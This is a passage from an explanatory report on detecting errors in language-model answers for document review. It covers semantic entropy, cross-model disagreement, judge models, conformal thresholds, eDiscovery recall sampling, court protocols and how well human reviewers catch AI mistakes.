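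To avoid generating several answers, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to estimate the entropy from a model's activations. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical estimate of the entropy that takes less computation.

### Newer models and questions about documents

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measured semantic entropy with Mistral 7B. Its AUROC was 0.64 on trivia but close to chance on questions about scientific papers (0.51) and questions that combine facts from several documents (0.53). Each set had about 100 questions, so these figures could easily be off by 0.1, and the model is small.

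The method didn't work much better on larger models. On SimpleQA, a closely related score based on how much a model's answers varied had an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the small models, going from 5 answers to 20 on trivia questions raised the AUROC by at most 0.06. Extra samples don't help reveal an error if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

### Consistent errors

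Suppose all ten answers about the water damage say that the policy covers it. There is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 if the policy excludes the damage, which would make all ten answers wrong. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this to the University of Oxford (2024) when the method came out, saying, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

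Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model made in its main answer and repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on these consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition of semantic entropy, since consistent errors have an entropy near 0 while some right answers vary a little. The other methods also did worse on consistent errors, which is more informative. Probes on the model's activations did best on them, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86.

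In the same study, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. The number of consistent errors depends on the temperature, which Tan and colleagues set at 0.5. Some of them would probably have varied at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

Other studies suggest that models often fail repeatedly on hard questions. Gemma 3 4B got 36.5% of Cacioli's 2,000 training questions wrong in all ten attempts. Its wrong answers to some of those questions may have varied between attempts, in which case semantic entropy could still have flagged them.

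*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but repeated itself less, so agreement among its answers was a slightly better guide to whether they were correct. A small exploratory check on Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence in the largest one.

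An insurer shouldn't expect half of its model's consistent answers to be wrong. Experts wrote those questions to be very hard, and with only four options a model can easily pick the same wrong one repeatedly. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the order of the options. A firm that asks a model to choose among "covered", "excluded" and "unclear" should therefore shuffle the options between samples.

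Researchers haven't yet established what causes most consistent errors. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. Two further causes are likely in document review:

- **An ambiguous clause that the model always reads one way.** A policy may cover "sudden" damage, which can mean either abrupt or unexpected. If the model always takes it to mean unexpected, ten answers will agree about a slow leak that a court might see differently.
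- **The same faulty passage.** If the search step returns the 2024 policy wording for a 2026 loss, all ten answers will rest on the wrong text. Running the search again with a reworded question might find the right version, but sampling more answers from the same passage won't.

In the Chubb experiment, five models repeated the same two errors in every trial, so the entropy of those answers would also have been 0.

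### Adding disagreement between models

A different model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error.

Hamidieh and colleagues, most of them at MIT, built a score on this idea. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, this simple choice worked better than more complicated ways of assembling the group. Software converts the answers into embeddings and measures how similar they are:

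```
Own variation    = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
Cross-model gap  = average similarity among the model's own answers
                   − average similarity between its answers and the group's
Total            = own variation + cross-model gap
                 = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the group's
```

Suppose we score two answers as 1 if they mean the same and 0 if they don't, and compare the model only with the others. The model says every time that the policy covers the water damage. One of four other models always agrees, and the other three always say the policy excludes it. The model's own variation is 0, so repeated sampling doesn't reveal a problem. The cross-model gap is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the total is also 0.75.

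The table compares ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five. The AUROCs are averages for the five models.

| Questions | One model's own variation | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: combining facts from several documents | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA: conversations about a passage | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA: trivia | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| QASPER: scientific papers | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.56 |

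The total score also raised GPT-4o's AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.59 to 0.70, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.58. The practical gain can be modest even where the AUROC rises a lot. When the researchers dropped the worst-scoring 20% of HotpotQA answers, accuracy on the rest was 69% with the total score and 66% with one model's own variation.

Using five models instead of one doesn't change the total number of answers, but loading the models takes time. On a single graphics processor, a run on trivia questions took 392 seconds with five models and 244 with one. With five processors in parallel, it took about 78 seconds. A firm that uses commercial models doesn't have to load them, but it would have to send its clients' documents to several vendors and agree terms with each.

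The method works best when a question has one right answer. Good summaries of the same file can differ, so disagreement between them is a weaker sign of error. Weaker models can also make a stronger model's right answers look doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on school maths problems, and using the total score there lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

Embeddings may be a poor choice for coverage questions, because "the policy covers this" and "the policy does not cover this" are similar sentences. Hamidieh and colleagues also measured whether one answer implies the other, and on trivia this gave a higher AUROC than embeddings for all five models.

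### When models share errors

Comparing models can't reveal an error they all make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This is compatible with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. The 87% covers only models that had already answered wrongly, and they had only three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% covers every question on which the first model made a consistent error, including those that the second model got right. A second model is therefore useful mainly because it may be right. If it is also wrong, it may well agree with the first.

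Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote of all 15 models. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, which beat 11 of the models but fell short of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, at 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. They attribute the vote's shortfall to shared errors, but the vote also counted weak and strong models equally.

Models are more likely to share errors if one is based on the other, but the relationship isn't always public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated link. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. When two leading products agree, a buyer may therefore learn less from it than the different brand names suggest.

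### A second model as judge

A cheaper option is to show the first model's answer to a second model and ask whether it is right. An error gets through if the judge accepts it, so what matters is how often both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

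```
Both accept = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured, they both accept 2.1%, about four times as many.

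In tests of 15 open models, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, even after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That share would be lower in a review where most answers are right. But the models judged ready-made statements, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

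Choosing a judge from a different model family helped little. In one version of the test, which used probes to read the models' judgments, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims if they were from the same family and 8.9% if they were from different families. In another version, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A firm should therefore pick the judge that makes the fewest errors on its own graded files, whichever company made it.

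Adding more judges also has limited value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. The judge assesses a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the policy covers this loss" and "the policy does not cover this loss". If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. Once the tendency to say yes was removed, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that both models made. It misses errors in which they accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those judgments are consistent with each other.

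A judge model does much better when it has something to check answers against. When Hamidieh and colleagues gave a model the correct answers and had it grade 100 responses, it disagreed with people on fewer than 6% of them. Document review has no answer key, but the firm can give the judge model the policy or contract. The firm should supply the whole document, because a judge model that sees only the passage the first model used can't tell if the search missed an amendment.

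### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it needs | Cost per question | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A line in the prompt | Almost nothing | Errors the model rates as doubtful | Errors it rates as certain |
| Quotation matching | Searchable text | Almost nothing | Invented or altered quotations | Real text that the model misreads or that no longer applies |
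| Probe | Activations and graded answers | Little, once trained | Varying errors and some consistent ones | Many errors on new subjects |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers and a way to group them | About ten answers | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
| Disagreement between models | Several models of similar ability | Five to ten answers | Errors particular to one model | Errors the models share |
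| Second model as judge | Another model and the document | One more answer | Errors the judge recognises | Errors the judge also accepts |

A firm that can't afford every check on every question has to decide when to use a second model. Some earlier systems did so only when the first model's answers varied. Hamidieh and colleagues found that this skips the cases where a second model helps most. Among the 5% of answers that varied least when a model was asked again, other models disagreed much more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. A firm can send a question straight to a person when the first model's answers vary, and use the second model to check answers that stay the same, where it is more useful.

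## Thresholds and sample checks: the Broiler Chicken review protocol

Every method of flagging doubtful answers misses some errors, so a firm also needs to know how many. Lawyers faced this problem before language models, when they began using software to sort large collections of emails for lawsuits. The Broiler Chicken price-fixing case produced one of the most detailed procedures for checking the sorting.

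In American civil cases, each side has to give the other the documents that match its requests, a process called discovery. The side that holds the documents also does the searching, so its opponent can't see what it missed. Wrongly rejecting a document is a confident wrong answer, and probably nobody will look at that document again.

Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) set out how both sides had to test their searches. The order covered technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and ranks or sorts the rest. Maura Grossman, a specialist in this kind of review, oversaw the process as special master, an outsider whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. The software was simpler than a language model, but the test doesn't depend on how the software works, and the order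 applied it even to reviews done entirely by people.

### Three groups and a blind second look

After a machine-assisted review, the side that did it divides the documents into three groups and takes a random sample from each:

| Group | Sample |
|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as relevant | 500 |
| Documents a person read and marked irrelevant | 500 |
| Documents the software excluded, which nobody read | 2,000 |

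A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 documents, mixed together, without seeing which group each came from or any earlier decision about it. The earlier decisions are hidden because a lawyer who saw that a colleague had rejected a document might be inclined to agree.

The lawyer's decisions give an estimate of recall, the share of the relevant documents in the collection that the review found:

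```
Found          = size of group 1 × relevant in sample 1 / 500
Wrongly marked = size of group 2 × relevant in sample 2 / 500
Never read     = size of group 3 × relevant in sample 3 / 2,000

Recall = found / (found + wrongly marked + never read)
```

Suppose the groups contain 50,000, 100,000 and 800,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 400, 20 and 15 relevant ones in the samples. The review then found about 40,000 relevant documents, people wrongly rejected about 4,000, and the software excluded about 6,000. Estimated recall is 40,000 of the 50,000 relevant documents, or 80%. Each of the 15 documents in the last sample represents 400 in its group, which is a good reason to make that sample the largest. Even so, the true recall could easily be six percentage points higher or lower.

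According to the order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but recall alone doesn't prove that a review was adequate or inadequate. The parties also have to consider what the missed documents contain. Fifty copies of an industry newsletter matter less than one email in which two rivals discuss prices. The side that did the review therefore gives its opponent the non-privileged missed documents from the samples and a table of the lawyer's decisions. If the two sides can't agree whether the search is complete, the special master decides.

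Competent reviewers often disagree about what is relevant, so a target of 70% to 80% is not as low as it may look. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, report that the overlap between professional reviewers in earlier studies was only 16% to 35%. Overlap is the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 60% to 81%. Even a careful review will therefore miss some documents that another lawyer would consider relevant.

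The recall estimate covers only documents that entered the review. If a keyword search removed documents beforehand, none of the three samples can contain them. The order states that it assumes the collection is already complete.

### How much a sample can establish

Suppose a language model finds 900 relevant documents and rejects 10,000. A lawyer reads 500 of the rejected ones, chosen at random, and finds that 5 are relevant. The share of rejected documents that are relevant, known as the elusion rate, is about 1%. That implies about 100 missed documents and a recall of 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%.

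The lawyer found only five relevant documents in the sample of 500, and another sample of that size might well have contained two or nine. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the elusion rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%. The model could therefore have missed about 30 to 230 documents, and its recall could be roughly 80% to 96%. If the lawyer had read 2,000 documents and found 20 relevant, the recall range would narrow to about 85% to 94%. These recall figures assume that all 900 accepted documents are relevant, which the Broiler Chicken protocol would test with its first sample.

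The same reasoning applies to a check that finds no errors. Suppose an insurer checks 300 randomly chosen answers from its claims tool and they are all right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and with a higher error rate it would be smaller. The insurer can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%. Dividing three by the number of answers checked gives approximately the same limit.

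That is a useful result, but a 1% error rate would still mean 100 errors in 10,000 answers. The bound also applies only to errors that the person checking would recognise.

### What courts have required of language models

In February 2025, the parties in a discrimination case against Tesla filed a proposed *Second Stipulated Order* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under the proposal, the two sides would try to agree on a statistically sound way to measure recall if Tesla used generative AI in place of lawyers to decide which documents were relevant, but it set no recall target.

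A July 2026 order in the same district, in *James v. Cerebras*, was much more specific. The plaintiffs are authors who accuse an AI company of training models on pirated books. The parties agreed that either side could use AI to select documents, provided it disclosed its prompts and sent the other side every change to them within three business days. They also agreed to sample the rejected documents at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and expected an elusion rate of no more than 3% (eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026).

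Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, points out that narrowing the margin of error from five percentage points to two makes the sample about six times as large. Under the usual worst-case formula, it grows from about 385 documents to 2,400. She also considers the 3% limit fairly aggressive.

A 3% limit alone doesn't guarantee that a review has found most of the relevant documents. If a review rejects 10,000 documents and 3% of them are relevant, it has missed 300. Its recall would be 75% if it found 900 relevant documents, but only 25% if it found 100. The elusion rate can be low simply because relevant documents are rare. The protocol also requires the parties to report recall, which is usually more informative.

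Another court refused to make a company disclose such figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn narrowed its documents with 25 search strings, then had Relativity aiR, a language-model tool, make the final decisions on relevance. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and error rates. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court denied the request on 30 June 2026 because LinkedIn had already disclosed that people were checking samples from each category, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown a specific deficiency. That standard is difficult to meet because the best evidence of missing documents is usually the sample that the other side hasn't disclosed.

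ComplexDiscovery reports that a retired judge and a colleague at the law firm DLA Piper call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role, although it doesn't bind other courts. "Accept" may be too strong a word because, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, the plaintiffs never challenged the use of the tool, so the court didn't have to decide whether it was good enough.

Two days later, another judge in the district took a different approach in a case about older ranking software. According to Berman and colleagues, the court ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant. Whether an opponent sees any measurements seems to depend largely on what the parties agreed at the start, so a party that wants a Broiler Chicken-style test should negotiate for one early.

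### Measured recall and precision

The law firm Redgrave published the most detailed recent measurements in June 2026. The firm compared aiR with ranking software and a team of 24 reviewers on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the earlier decisions and found 73 relevant ones.

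The table combines figures from Cormack and Grossman with figures from *Results Are In*, a post by the study's lead author, Robert Keeling, on the website of the company that sells aiR. Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | aiR | Ranking software and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% (78% to 94%) | 64% (52% to 75%) |
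| Precision | 29% (23% to 35%) | 39% (30% to 48%) |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The human team missed more than a third of the relevant documents, even though its elusion rate was about 3%, the limit in the Cerebras protocol. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team checked its work in the standard way, by sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant ones. The check couldn't detect documents that reviewers had read and wrongly marked irrelevant. The second Broiler Chicken sample covers those documents, so it would probably have exposed the problem.

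Reviewers caused most of the misses. The ranking software passed them 97% of the relevant documents, and they rejected about a third of those.

Cormack and Grossman argue that the comparison is unfair because a document in the human workflow counted as found only if junior reviewers approved it, while aiR's choices needed no approval. If aiR's choices had also needed the reviewers' approval, its recall would have been 59.5%, slightly below the human workflow's 64%. Without the approval step in either workflow, recall would have been 88% for aiR and 97% for the ranking software.

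However, the second comparison overstates the ranking software's performance. To reach 97%, it had to forward 34,409 documents, or three quarters of the collection, whereas aiR marked about 10,000 as relevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that handling that many documents would probably be disproportionate. Their better evidence comes from a newer version of the older technology, which learned from 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions and roughly matched aiR. They developed that method themselves, but the result is still a good reason not to credit language models with all of the improvement over the human team.

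Keeling attributes the low precision partly to relevant documents being rare, at about 7% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman reply that reviews in a 2009 test reached 67% to 88% precision when only about 1% of the documents were relevant. The difficult legal standard and the choice of threshold may explain more of the low precision. aiR sorts documents into categories, and to achieve 88% recall, Redgrave counted even the "marginal" ones as relevant. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the two strongest categories, aiR's overlap with the expert rose from 28% to 42%.

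When the expert later looked again at 151 documents that aiR had marked relevant and he had not, this time with aiR's reasoning, he changed his mind about ten. Counting those ten as relevant would raise aiR's recall only from 88% to 89%. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the reasoning was right or merely persuasive. The Broiler Chicken order avoids the risk of a reviewer being swayed by wrong reasoning by requiring a blind second review.

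All these figures come from one collection, one team and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid cases were also widely reported, so the model's training data may have included more about them than about an ordinary dispute.

### Which answers to accept

A sample can show how reliable a whole review is, but a claims manager also has to decide which individual answers to use without a check. Suppose human review costs $40 per answer and an error that gets through costs $2,000. Accepting an answer unchecked is cheaper on average if:

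```
chance of error × $2,000 < $40
chance of error < 2%
```

The threshold L/(1+L) from OpenAI's analysis of guessing follows the same logic, except that abstaining carries no penalty in that analysis. The 2% figure assumes that the human reviewer catches every error. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, a check would be worth paying for only when the chance of error was above 4%.

A firm can estimate the chance of error from stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement between models, but it has to test the estimate on graded answers first. In the earlier example, a firm graded 300 answers and found that even those with the highest confidence were wrong 8% of the time. At these prices, that firm should have people check everything.

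A better tool would give the firm a real choice. Suppose it grades 1,000 answers, ranks them by confidence and considers accepting different numbers from the top:

| Answers accepted | Errors among them | Error rate | Cost of reviewing the rest | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 800 | 12 | 1.5% | $8,000 | $24,000 | $32,000 |
| 600 | 4 | 0.7% | $16,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
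| 400 | 2 | 0.5% | $24,000 | $4,000 | $28,000 |
| 0 | 0 | – | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

Accepting more answers saves review time but lets in more errors. The 2% limit applies to the error rate among the least certain answers the firm accepts. If the firm accepts 800 answers instead of 600, the average error rate is still only 1.5%, but the additional 200 answers contain 8 errors, a rate of 4%. Checking those 200 costs $8,000 and prevents $16,000 of losses, so the firm should stop at about 600.

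This trade-off depends on how well the scores rank the answers, which rescaling doesn't change. When Abbasli and colleagues removed the least confident answers of Llama 3.1 8B to trivia questions, the average error rate among the rest was 52% both before and after rescaling. Another scoring method lowered it to 40%, although its scores were much worse calibrated. A firm should therefore compare tools by their error rates on the share of answers it plans to accept.

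### Conformal methods

A threshold that lets through 4 errors in 1,000 graded answers may let through more in the next 1,000. Conformal methods allow for this when they set the threshold, and in return they offer a stated guarantee. One simple version works like this:

1. The firm grades a set of n answers, each of which has a confidence score.
2. It chooses a limit, α (alpha), for the share of all questions that may end in an accepted wrong answer.
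3. It finds the lowest threshold that satisfies the formula below.
4. The software accepts new answers that score above the threshold and sends the others to a person.

```
(accepted wrong answers in the graded set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

With 999 graded answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through up to nine errors, because (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) is 1%. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the next question as another accepted error, which makes at most ten among 1,000 questions. If the new question is the same kind of case as the graded ones, it is no more likely than any of the others to be one of the ten, so the chance that it ends in an accepted error is at most 1%.

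The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence scores to be well calibrated. If the scores are poor, the threshold will be very high and people will have to check most of the answers.

The 1% limit is a percentage of all questions, not just of accepted answers. If the software accepts 200 of 1,000 answers and ten of those 200 are wrong, the firm has met its limit, but 5% of the answers it relies on are wrong. The limit also holds only on average across the sets of answers the firm might have graded, so the threshold from any one set may give an error rate somewhat above 1%.

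The same formula can set the threshold for removing doubtful claims from a longer answer. An answer then counts as wrong if any false claim remains in it, and a higher threshold removes more claims. Abbasli and colleagues' claim-scoring system already keeps claims above a threshold and flags the rest for a search or a human check, but it doesn't offer a conformal guarantee. They conclude that questions with false premises also need a search or cross-examination by another model.

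Deleting uncertain claims is riskier in document review than in trivia. Suppose an answer reads "The policy covers burst pipes. It does not apply if the house was vacant for 60 days." If the software rates the second sentence as uncertain and deletes it, the remaining sentence may be true but could mislead the owner of a vacant house. Keeping the second sentence and flagging it as uncertain is usually safer.

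Abstaining on the whole answer avoids that problem. In principle, a model with well-calibrated token probabilities would need no graded examples, since it could answer only when its probability was above 98% and be wrong at most 2% of the time. Chat models are too overconfident for this, so Plaut and colleagues set their threshold with 20 graded questions. Their method wasn't conformal, and 20 examples are too few for a strict guarantee. Even if the threshold let through no wrong answers among the 20, the conformal formula would give a bound of 1/21, or nearly 5%.

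### New policy forms and rare claims

Conformal guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the graded ones. Suppose an insurer sets a 1% limit using claims under its 2024 homeowner's policy. The 2026 policy moves the water-damage deductible to a separate page, and the model keeps confidently reporting a figure from the old place. If 10% of questions about the new form end in accepted errors, and a fifth of all claims use that form, the overall rate is:

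```
0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%
```

That is almost three times the promised limit, and it will approach 10% as customers move to the new policy. The confidence scores don't reveal the problem because they are as high as before.

An insurer can avoid this by having people check every answer about a new form until it has enough graded examples to set a new threshold. A 1% limit requires at least 99 graded examples with no accepted errors, since (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) is 1%. Regular spot checks would also help. If 10% of the answers about the new form were wrong, rechecking 30 of them at random would find at least one error 96% of the time.

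A change to the model can also invalidate the guarantee, even if the documents stay the same, and an insurer can't retest its threshold if it doesn't know the model has changed. Twigger mentions that lawyers' AI tools often prompt them to relaunch almost every day, and wonders whether the parties in the Cerebras case have to document each new version.

Rare cases cause another problem, because a guarantee about the average error rate can hold even when the rate for one group is very high. Suppose an insurer asks its tool 10,000 questions, of which 200 concern houses destroyed by fire. The software accepts 60 wrong answers about the fires and 40 about everything else. Those 100 errors meet the 1% limit, even though the software accepted wrong answers to 30% of the fire questions. If each fire error costs $50,000 and each other error costs $2,000, the fire errors cost $3 million and the others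 cost $80,000.

The insurer could set a separate threshold for fire claims, but it would need enough graded examples of them. If fire claims made up the same 2% of a graded set of 999, the set would contain only about 20 of them, too few to support a 1% limit. Having people check all 200 fire answers would cost $8,000.

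## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Sending a doubtful answer to a person prevents a loss only if that person notices when it is wrong. People who see only the model's answer are poor at spotting errors. They do better when they can compare the answer with the document, but even experienced professionals accept many wrong suggestions.

### Judging an answer by its wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study online in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

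The 301 participants in the two main experiments were American adults, most of whom had no expertise in the topics covered. Each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

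| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

People given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the two could be separated fairly well using the models' token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

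Longer explanations made this worse. In the second experiment, people were more confident in long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A claims manager may therefore trust a detailed coverage analysis more than a brief one even when it is no more accurate.

The second experiment also varied how sure the models sounded. They explained the same answers using "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. The last column of the table shows the estimated results if a model always chose the phrase that matched its token probabilities.

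The results in that column are simulated. The researchers showed people all three kinds of wording regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the responses where the wording matched that confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. For GPT-3.5, though, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than with ordinary explanations. A follow-up with 81 people and different rewording gave similar results.

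Matched wording didn't help people answer the questions correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and 82% of the time it was the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. A reviewer can use hedges to decide which answers to check, but needs knowledge or a source to correct those answers, and these participants had neither. The models are now obsolete, but that matters less than usual because the study is mostly about readers.

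### Law students with the court file

People reviewing documents can check the source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers who had it in front of them. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In Los Angeles debt cases, court staff must check that the plaintiff's papers meet more than a dozen requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. The files average about 55 pages.

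The researchers trained 66 law students and gave each 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly assigned the students to work alone or with an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and quotations that software had located in the file, and students could open the page each quotation came from.

Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% with the assistant, and the time per requirement fell by 26%, from about 49 seconds to 37. The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages. For example, errors about how much was owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%.

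The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements tested, though these differences weren't statistically significant. They also accepted some of its wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The assisted students found 94% of the cases in which the plaintiff asked for more than the original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for the unaided students, but only 63% of the defects in the evidence of the debtor's address, compared with 68%. Both groups missed half the defects in the chain of ownership of the debt. There were between 6 and 19 defects of each kind, so the differences may be due to chance. An insurer running a similar trial should still report the share of defects found as a separate figure,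 because overall accuracy can rise even if that share does not.

Pointing reviewers to the source seems to work better than summarising it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues' summary of the results, highlighting passages cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

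Language models have helped more with legal writing as they have improved. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) describes a later trial in which 127 students used either OpenAI's o1-preview or Vincent AI, a legal research tool. Both tools substantially improved quality in four of six assignments.

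AI can also make good work worse. At the end of a University of Minnesota trial, all of the approximately 100 students used AI to revise a memo. Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* suggests that AI replaced careful thinking in the memos that got worse. A firm whose best lawyers use AI to revise finished work should check that the changes are improvements.

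### Experienced reviewers and wrong suggestions

Most of these participants were students, and few of the experiments measured how often people accept planted errors. Published tests of this kind on claims staff are hard to find, and the clearest evidence comes from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

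| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate the danger for a simple question about a lease, such as the rent, because the reviewer can look up the answer. Deciding whether an exclusion covers a slow leak is more like rating a mammogram, because both take judgment. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also reports a randomised trial in which doctors tended to follow a language model's diagnosis even when it was wrong.

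Some professionals are harder to sway. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who received computer-generated risk scores about defendants. The studies don't suggest that judges relied too heavily on the scores, and a field trial with a sample of 1,891 found no effect on the main outcomes. The scores didn't come from language models, though, and a judge may find a score easier to ignore than a well-written argument.

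The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work. Many review screens probably also make correcting an answer more work than accepting it. If an adjuster can accept an answer with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, more errors will get through.

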